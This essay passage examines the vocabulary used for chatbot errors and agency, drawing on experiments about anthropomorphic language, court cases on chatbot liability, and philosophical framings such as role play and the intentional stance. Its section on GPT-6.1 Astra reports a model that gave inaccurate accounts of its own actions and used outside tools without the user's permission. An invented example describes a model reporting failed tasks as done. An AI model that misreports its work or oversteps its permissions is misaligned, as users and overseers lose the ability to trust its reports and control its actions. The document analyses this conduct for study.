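| Hallucinate | A conscious experience of perceiving something that isn't there | The model seemed to see a date |
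| Confabulate | A gap in memory, which the person fills without meaning to deceive | The model seemed to remember a date |
| Lie | A belief that the statement is false and, on most accounts, an intention to deceive | The model took the date to be wrong and gave it anyway |
| Bullshit | Indifference to whether the statement is true | The model didn't care whether the date was right |

"Hallucinate" is the least suitable of these terms. There is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences, and producing a sentence is more like acting than perceiving, so the word works poorly even as a loose comparison. Pantsar and Fabry add that researchers don't agree on what hallucinations are, and they raise the same objection to "confabulate". But that objection would also rule out "memory" as a name for the part of a computer that stores data, and that name is useful even though psychologists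 disagree about how to define and divide up human memory.

"Confabulate" seems better than Pantsar and Fabry allow, because it captures the way a model puts something plausible where it has no information. They object, correctly, that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember and isn't trying to make sense of its life, as people often are when they confabulate. But they also accept that a metaphor doesn't need to match in every respect. Three different wrong dates look more like guesses than lies.

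Pantsar and Fabry object to the word "bullshit" because it implies a speaker who has an agenda and is engaged in some activity, which they say isn't true of a chatbot. Hicks and colleagues suggest that people may treat ChatGPT as though it had intentions. Pantsar and Fabry reply that this changes the subject, because a system doesn't have intentions just because people can describe it as having them.

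They also point out that false output isn't usually a fault in the software. Developers build a language model to be right most of the time, and the same process produces both right and wrong answers. A word for an abnormal episode, such as "hallucination", hides this. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word for that reason, but offer no direct evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 mentions in a footnote that the term may suggest human qualities, but still uses it.

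Even "mistake", the word in Pantsar and Fabry's title, can imply that the model was trying to get something right, since a person who makes a mistake usually was. Pantsar and Fabry avoid this implication by using the standard of developers, who want accurate answers, and users, who expect them. By that standard, an inaccurate answer is a mistake whether or not the model was trying to be accurate.

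Pantsar and Fabry doubt that everyone knows a chatbot doesn't literally hallucinate. They argue that people understand that a thermostat doesn't literally "want" anything, but may not be as clear about a chatbot, because it replies to them in sentences. Whether human terms mislead people in this way needs to be tested by experiment.

### What the experiments found

Inie and colleagues tested whether human terms make people trust a product more. They invented 16 AI products, such as a financial recommender and a patrol drone, and grouped them into eight pairs of the same type. For each product they wrote one short description in human terms and one without them. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human terms and the other not. For each pair, they chose which product they would trust or which would give better output.

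| Question | Chose the product described in human terms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you trust for yourself? | 2,544 of 4,985 choices | 51.0% |
| Which would give better output for its users? | 2,529 of 4,968 choices | 50.9% |
| Trust for yourself, recommender systems only | 351 of 629 choices | 55.8% |
| Trust for yourself, personal assistants only | 348 of 624 choices | 55.8% |

Human terms made no detectable difference to trust overall. The results were not significantly different from the 50 per cent or so expected by chance (for personal trust, χ² = 2.13, *p* = 0.14). Human terms did help a little with recommender systems and personal assistants. In the first of the study's two rounds, people preferred the drones described without human terms, but this preference did not reappear in the second. The study included many such comparisons, so some of these differences are probably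 due to chance.

Many participants' comments showed plainly that they were thinking about the products rather than the wording. One trusted AI more with carrying goods than with carrying people. Others picked whichever product seemed likely to do less harm if it failed. The study is therefore evidence against a large general effect of human terms on choices between imaginary products. It can't show how those terms affect someone who uses a real chatbot for months.

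Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people in the United States questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages drawn from published articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions with or without human terms. A fifth group read articles that warned of severe dangers from AI. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test, with between 162 and 191 in each of the first four groups and 97 in the fifth.

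The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, Hou and colleagues found evidence that the human terms had either no immediate effect or a small one. The articles about danger did change people's views substantially, so the questions could detect a change.

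This result matters for Placani's warning about blame. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they are. One version of the text on recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other described algorithms that companies use to make predictions. The second version mentioned the companies, as critics of human terms recommend, but this made no substantial difference to whom participants held responsible. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language. They also cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy that found no overall effect of similar wording on judgements about AI products.

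Both experiments measured opinions and choices, so neither tested the kind of harm done by the Grok headlines, which falsely reported that xAI had acknowledged a failure and begun to fix it. A reader could have believed that report while thinking of Grok only as software.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied people's existing beliefs about a chatbot, regardless of the words that had shaped them. Their 410 American participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing one attributed to ChatGPT. The attributed answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the 410 participants'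 own answers.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to switch (*r* = −0.10). The data were about 50 times as probable with no correlation as with a positive one (the Bayes factor). Among people who gave ChatGPT low ratings for feelings such as happiness and fear, a rating ten points higher out of 100 for intelligence, which included memory and reasoning, went with about three percentage points more switching. Higher ratings for feelings went with slightly less switching.

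People who think a chatbot is clever seem more likely to follow its advice on facts, but people who think it has feelings don't. The study can't show that either belief causes the behaviour. Its questions were about population, and people might give more weight to a chatbot's supposed feelings when they ask it about a divorce.

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often. Experiments that only ask people how far they trust a system could therefore be misleading.

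Human-like design may have stronger effects than descriptions in human terms. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, though none of these was evidence of how well it drove.

### False beliefs and autonomy

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argued in 2025 that human-like chatbots undermine their users' autonomy by giving them false beliefs. One way to spell out an argument of this kind is as follows:

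1. A person makes a decision autonomously only if she isn't badly mistaken about the things on which it turns.
2. Human-like chatbots lead users to believe, falsely, that they care about the user or understand her.
3. Some users make decisions because of this belief, such as confiding in a chatbot or continuing to pay for one.
4. So those decisions are not fully autonomous.

The first step needs limits, since people constantly act on false beliefs. Someone who takes an umbrella because she misread the forecast has still decided for herself. The argument is more convincing when a product's design encourages the false belief and the company profits from it. Magnus and colleagues quote the slogan of the companion chatbot Replika, "the AI companion who cares". A customer who subscribes because she believes this has a better complaint than someone who misread a forecast.

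The number of users the second step applies to is an empirical question. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT an average of 12 out of 100 for feelings and other experiences, and 43 per cent gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness. People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT's consciousness higher, while frequent use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. Companion apps may encourage the belief that chatbots are conscious, or people inclined to believe it may be more likely to use them. Either way, the argument is stronger for companion apps than for a chatbot answering a question about Madrid.

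### Users who know the facts

Many users know they are typing to a program and still respond as if to a speaker. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems don't have them. They do this most reliably when a system produces language and responds to their actions, as chatbots do.

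*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis named after one user's complaint, examines records of real conversations in which people noticed that a chatbot had given them false information. They challenged its claims, and some tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, as a teacher tests a pupil.

This behaviour doesn't show that the users believed the chatbot had a mind, since people also swear at objects they know can't understand them, such as printers. Typing "That's wrong, it's Madrid" is a good way to get a better answer from a chatbot, whatever the user believes about it. Some users may have been absorbed in a game, as Mallory suggested of Weizenbaum's secretary and ELIZA.

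Marchegiani's argument doesn't apply to such users, because they have no false belief about what the chatbot is, but they can still trust it too much. Jim Everett, a psychologist who studies trust in AI, told Ball that chatbots are good enough at many tasks to lull even people who know the risks into a false sense of security. These people trust the next answer because they have little time, the last twenty answers were fine, and this one sounds plausible, not because they think the chatbot has a mind.

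A notice that reads "You are talking to a machine" would correct anyone who thought the chatbot was a person, but it would do little for these users, who already know it is a machine. A note that the program had found no source for a particular date would help them more, whether or not the note began with "I'm sorry".

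## What critics propose in place of human terms, and the case for keeping them

Some critics would like people always to describe what a chatbot did without implying that it knew or cared about anything, as in "The program found no source for the date." Others would keep verbs such as "say" but make the subject the company or a character that the chatbot plays. Defenders of human terms reply that words such as "believe" and "deceive" help people predict what a system will do. Each view suggests a different replacement for "The chatbot told me that Madrid is the capital of Spain."

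### Describing the process

The plainest replacement is "I typed a question, and the program generated the sentence 'Madrid is the capital of Spain.'" Emily Bender favours language of this kind and has called chatbots "synthetic text-extruding machines". Rehak would also change how people talk about other machines, and prefers "automated driving" to "autonomous driving" because people set the goals and rules that the car follows. He objects to saying that AI systems "act" or "decide", since he thinks doing so requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility for the result. He points out that a chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions because its developers built in randomness. He also says that, strictly speaking, language models can't make mistakes, though a false answer is still a mistake by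 Pantsar and Fabry's standard, which is what developers and users want.

"The program generated the sentence" is accurate whether the sentence gives the capital of Spain as Madrid or Barcelona. A complete description of the calculation would predict every reply, apart from the randomness in choosing words, but nobody can work through billions of multiplications to decide whether to trust an answer. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has suggested a paraphrase between these extremes. He says that someone who asks a language model for the capital of Spain is really asking which words are most likely to follow "The capital of Spain is", given the distribution of words in a vast body of public text. This paraphrase correctly implies that a model will do worse on facts that few people have written about. It fits a model trained only to predict text better than a current chatbot, because post-training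 and search results also change the probabilities.

The most useful process descriptions therefore include what went into a particular reply. A reader who is told "The program generated this date without finding a source" has a reason to doubt the date, while one who is told "The program generated this sentence after retrieving section 5 of the Spanish constitution" can check that section.

Mechanical language can also be less neutral than it seems. Rehak says that AI systems have no internal representation at all, which is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. "The program generated the sentence" leaves open whether the program also believed it, just as a doctor can describe how a guide's tongue moves without denying that the guide told a tourist something. A writer who adds "merely" before "generated" denies that the program believed the sentence, and needs an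 argument for that.

### Assigning the words to the company

Another option is to say "OpenAI is responsible for the statement that Madrid is the capital of Spain." The best-known legal decision holding a company responsible for its chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. The airline didn't pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

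Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized the airline's position as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission. He replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

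He treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. This reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found all five. None of them concerns what the chatbot believed or intended, and he didn't need a theory of proxy assertion. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt would have saved the same $650.88 if the airline had honoured the chatbot's reply, but Rivers based the award on the airline's carelessness, not on a promise by the chatbot.

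It is less clear how this reasoning would apply to a general chatbot. An airline's customers can reasonably expect it to know its own fares, while the makers of general chatbots warn users to expect errors. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, and the journalist hadn't believed the statement. Defamation and negligent misrepresentation have different requirements, so the two decisions don't conflict. But they suggest that a warning may protect a company better when its chatbot answers questions on any subject than when it answers questions about the company's own business.

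Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that warnings are not enough. They note that Microsoft advertised its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant" while telling users to double-check the facts. They worry most about what they call careless speech, which lacks appropriate care for truth. It includes subtle errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers in a confident tone, which are harder to notice than an invented article. For example, "La Paz is the capital of Bolivia" sounds as good as the sentence about Madrid. The Bolivian government does sit in La Paz, but the constitution names Sucre as the capital. One such answer does little harm, but Wachter and colleagues worry about the effect of millions of them on science, education and public knowledge.

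Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in European law, and most of these apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they identify is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory suggestions from its autocomplete feature. They propose that companies providing general-purpose models, or commercial products built on them, should have a new duty to reduce careless speech. Companies would have to align their models more closely with reliable sources and draw on a wider range of them. The researchers want open, democratic processes to help decide which sources are reliable.

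The European Union has not adopted such a duty. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, one of the laws Wachter and colleagues had examined. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it mainly concerns injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose only harm was a false belief about Bolivia.

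Rehak says AI systems can't even talk nonsense carelessly, because carelessness requires a motive and some grasp of the listener. This objection is fair if "careless" describes the chatbot, but not if it describes the company. Rivers, for instance, found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

Naming the company identifies who is responsible for a reply, but it does little to help a user predict whether the next reply will be true. It can also be inaccurate, as when newspapers attributed Grok's apology to xAI. A company can be responsible for words it never chose to say, so "OpenAI is responsible for the reply" is usually safer than "OpenAI said".

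### Playing a part

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. Post-training and the developers' instructions set up a character, usually a helpful and well-informed assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. In these terms, the Madrid exchange becomes "The chatbot, in the role of a well-informed assistant, produced the answer that such an assistant would give." Unlike Mallory's account of make-believe, in which the user pretends, this proposal describes how the system behaves.

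They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person normally chooses the object at the start, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each may fit all the earlier answers. So the model is less like an actor playing one part than like a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

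This helps to separate different kinds of false output. A model may make something up, repeat an error from its training text, or play a character who deceives people. Generating the answer several times can help show which has happened. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it made them up. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, a model without search would still answer "Madrid" nearly every time, because its information would be out of date. A chatbot instructed to play a dishonest car dealer might consistently say that a car had one previous owner, but give the correct number once the instruction was removed. Role play also fits Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2 filled a diary entry with riverside walks and birdsong.

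The comparison with acting doesn't hold for facts. An actor can play a brilliant mathematician without knowing any mathematics because someone else has written the lines, but a chatbot in the same role has to produce the proof itself. Likewise, the "well-informed assistant" can name Madrid only if the model, or a page it has retrieved, supplies the right answer. Calling the reply role play therefore doesn't show that the information belongs only to the character.

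Describing a chatbot's behavior as role play also does not make its consequences less real. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a system playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wanted to survive, if it had access to tools such as email. A company that answered a complaint by saying its chatbot was only playing a part would still have to explain who had set it up to play that part.

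### Communication without understanding

The sociologist Elena Esposito would stop asking whether chatbots are intelligent, since researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito (2025) proposes the term "artificial communication" instead. She relies on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account, in which communication succeeds when the receiver uses a message to produce information of her own, whatever the sender had in mind. On this account, a program without thoughts can take part in communication. It couldn't if communication moved a thought from one mind to another, as people often assume. Esposito gives her own article as an example, since each reader forms new thoughts from it rather than receiving hers.

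In these terms, the Madrid exchange becomes "I communicated with ChatGPT, and from its reply I formed the information that Madrid is the capital of Spain." The word "with" distinguishes chatbots from search engines. A search engine links to pages that people wrote, so the user communicates with those people. As Esposito writes in *Answer engines and other communication partners*, "One communicates through Google Search, not with Google Search." A chatbot produces a reply that perhaps nobody has put in those words before, so the user communicates with the program.

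Esposito's account also has practical uses. She observes that people still use search engines when it matters who wrote something and how they put it. Some chatbots combine chat with search. Perplexity, for example, has let users restrict a search to academic databases, news outlets or a discussion site such as Reddit, and choose which company's model searches and answers. Esposito compares choosing a model with deciding whether to talk to a doctor or a friend.

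Pütz and Esposito (2024) examined repair, conversation analysts' term for how speakers deal with trouble such as a misunderstanding. They argue that chatbots manage it by using feedback from the person, not by understanding the conversation. If a user types "No, I meant the capital of Catalonia," the program can then produce "Barcelona". If they are right, chatbots should do worse when the user doesn't notice the trouble, and make mistakes when the user's correction is itself wrong. Programs that run code or search the web also get feedback from sources other than the user, so the explanation covers only part of what current systems do.

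Luhmann's idea of success doesn't require truth. If a user reads "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" and believes it, the user has still formed information in his sense. Esposito doesn't claim otherwise. She says that false output comes from the same process as useful output, and that a system can't recognise false output because it has no access to anything beyond its data. The second claim is too strong, given the evidence that models carry some signal of whether an answer is doubtful. But her account explains well how people can get information from text that no person wrote, and someone who also wants to know whether the information is true can use the ordinary notion of truth. Even Esposito doesn't avoid human terms completely, since she writes that powerful reasoning models tend to become "somewhat more self-confident".

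Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard for communication. He follows Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who speak to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, that it is appropriate to say it, and that they are sincere. A tourist could challenge a guide on any of these claims. Monti argues that a chatbot has no experience of the world, no place among other people and no inner states to support them. He calls it a "linguistic machine", which performs like a speaker but isn't a communicative agent. On his view, the Madrid reply's claim to truth derives only from the people who wrote the training texts. Monti and Esposito largely agree about what the program does, but disagree about whether to call it a participant in communication.

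"Communication partner" also has the disadvantage of naming the program but not the company. Esposito does worry about who controls such systems. Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, discusses what she calls the problem of "control over control", the difficulty of managing systems that change how people communicate but whose workings are hard to see. But a court would still need another term for the party that has to pay.

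### Giving up the contrast between real and apparent speech

All these proposals distinguish what a chatbot seems to do from what it really does. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that people should stop relying on this distinction, and point out that very different judgements of chatbots depend on it. Yann LeCun, then a leading researcher at Meta, said that the public saw ChatGPT as revolutionary but that its technique was not. Critics such as Bender say that chatbots seem to understand language but don't. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed in 2022 that real sentience, or something close to it, lay behind the sentences of the company's LaMDA system.

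Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace this way of thinking to Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem to speak with intelligence but only repeat themselves when questioned. His complaint was about all writing, including the human writing that people now contrast with machine output. Part of it also doesn't apply to chatbots, which reply to questions.

In place of the contrast, they describe a process in which the user, the developers, the company and the program all take part. The result is simply text, neither real speech nor fake speech. Following the literary theorist Roland Barthes, Gunkel adds in *Does Writing have a Future?* that any text gets its meaning from people reading it, not from an author's intention. The Madrid exchange then becomes "The user, the program and its makers produced the text 'Madrid is the capital of Spain' together, and the user made it meaningful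 by reading it."

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answer the charge of relativism by saying that people can set standards of truth and meaning together and keep revising them, without any absolute foundation. They don't deny that the world contains things that sentences are about. Their account of standards is plausible for the rules that make a city a capital, because people did settle those together. But given those rules, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is false, however many participants helped to produce the sentence.

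People also contrast appearance with reality in everyday ways that don't depend on Plato. ChatGPT appeared to be reading Amanda Guinzburg's essays, but it hadn't retrieved them. Grok's post looked like an apology from xAI, but the company hadn't made one. Anyone who gives up the contrast needs another way to explain what was wrong in these cases.

Shared authorship could also spread responsibility too widely. Moffatt typed the question about bereavement fares, and so would count as one of the producers of the false reply. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answer that developers and users should start from their obligations to other people and judge the technology by those. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether Air Canada owed Moffatt $650.88. They also discuss a more useful idea from Foucault, who argued that texts came to have authors partly because societies wanted someone to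 hold responsible for them. If so, a court can assign responsibility for a chatbot's text without first finding out who was really speaking, which is roughly what Rivers did.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the best-known defence of human terms for machines. He described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, she assumes it works as its makers intended, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at the time she set. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

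Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Its opponent can't work out the state of every circuit, but he can expect it to move its queen out of danger, because it "sees" the threat and "wants" to win. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot as believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain and wanting to be helpful. She would then predict that it will answer "no" if she asks whether Barcelona is the capital, and "Madrid" if she asks where the national parliament meets. These predictions are usually right, and she couldn't make them from the description "the program generated text".

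The stance works less well if the user attributes the wrong goals. Someone who assumed that ChatGPT wanted to help Guinzburg would have expected it to read her essays before commenting on them. Someone who assumed that it wanted to seem like a person, the goal Hicks and colleagues attributed to it, would have been better able to predict that it would comment without reading them. That goal is less helpful for explaining why a chatbot runs a search before answering.

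Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such descriptions. Some regard them as useful fictions. For Dennett, to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, so a chatbot that passed this test would have beliefs of a kind. A person can use the stance without accepting this view, and predicting a system's behaviour successfully is not evidence that the system feels anything. Dennett strongly opposed chatbots that pass for human. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he compared them to counterfeit money and called for penalties for those who make "counterfeit people". One can therefore defend the word "believes" as a tool for prediction and still object to a chatbot designed to seem human.

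### The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reports about an OpenAI model in September 2026 show both the value and the danger of this vocabulary. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not. A *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, gave two reasons. In internal tests, the model showed more deception than its predecessor. It also tended to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

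Reuters explained the first finding more plainly in a report that CNA published as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, writing that the deception included "failing to accurately disclose actions it had or had not taken". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who used milder words. Gangwar (2026) went to the other extreme with the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

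| Wording | Where it appeared | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work | Jain, in Rai | There was some fault in its reports |
| It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately | CNA | Its reports didn't match what it had done |
| It "wasn't always honest" | Mint | It lacked a virtue that people can have |
| It "lied, cheated" | Gangwar | It believed that its reports were false, and broke rules to gain something |
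| It tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers | Gangwar | It had a plan, and particular people in mind |

A purely mechanical account might read, "In some tests, the text of the model's report did not match the record of its actions." This is accurate but leaves out something a user would want to know. In an invented example, two models each attempt 1,000 tasks, fail at 200 of them, and give a false report 62 times.

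| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks that it reported as done | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Completed tasks that it reported as not done | 2 of 800 (0.25%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |
| All false reports | 62 of 1,000 | 62 of 1,000 |

The mechanical sentence fits both models equally well, but Model B's errors are merely poor record-keeping, while nearly all of Model A's make its work look better than it was. Calling Model A "deceptive" marks this difference and lets the user know to check its reports of success in particular. Some researchers define deception in this functional way. In a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues counted a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth, leaving aside whether it has beliefs of its own.

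The pattern alone doesn't show that Model A's false reports serve any purpose. People usually write "done" at the end of a task, so the model might have picked up the habit from its training text. Testers could check whether it had recorded the failure in its working notes. They could also tell it that someone would compare its report with the record. If false reports of success then fell from 60 to 10 while the rest of its work stayed the same, that would be evidence against mere habit. Someone who had described the model as "deceptive" would have expected that change.

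Neither result would justify everything in Gangwar's headline. The published finding of inaccurate disclosure doesn't by itself show that the model had the belief or the intention that lying usually requires, though the working notes might be evidence of a state resembling the belief. "Cheated" is harder to justify, because neither fault Jain described is clearly cheating. Both words can also lead readers to blame the model, when OpenAI had trained it, tested it and decided not to release it.

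### Choosing between the wordings

A good description of a chatbot's reply should help people predict what the system will do, make clear who is responsible for it, and not imply that the system does or doesn't have a mind. The table applies these tests to the Madrid exchange.

| Wording | Does it help predict behaviour? | Does it show who is responsible? | Does it leave the question of mind open? |
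|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT told me" | Somewhat | No | Not if telling requires beliefs |
| "The program generated the sentence" | Only with details such as its sources | Only if it names the developer | Yes, unless "merely" comes before the verb |
| "OpenAI is responsible for the reply" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The chatbot played a well-informed assistant" | Yes, especially how replies change with the prompt | No | Mostly, though it suggests an actor behind the part |
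| "I communicated with ChatGPT" | A little | No | Yes, if communication doesn't require thought |
| "The user, the program and its makers produced the text" | No | It names everyone, which may mean nobody | It treats the question as misguided |
| "ChatGPT believes that Madrid is the capital" | Yes, on familiar questions | No | Only if "believes" is just a tool for prediction |

No wording passes all three tests, mainly because predicting a system and holding someone responsible for it require different information. How much this matters depends on the setting. Saying "ChatGPT told me that Madrid is the capital" at dinner does little harm, since everyone knows roughly what happened and nobody needs to settle who is legally responsible. The experiments on human terms also give little reason to think that it changes anyone's opinion of AI.

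A journalist, a court or a safety researcher can combine a process description with the company's name, and add a term such as "deceptive" where the evidence shows a pattern that the term helps to predict. A journalist might write of GPT-6.1 Astra, "In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes gave false reports of its own actions, and the company decided not to release it." If the tests also showed that the false reports mostly hid failures, the journalist could call them deceptive and explain that the word describes this pattern.
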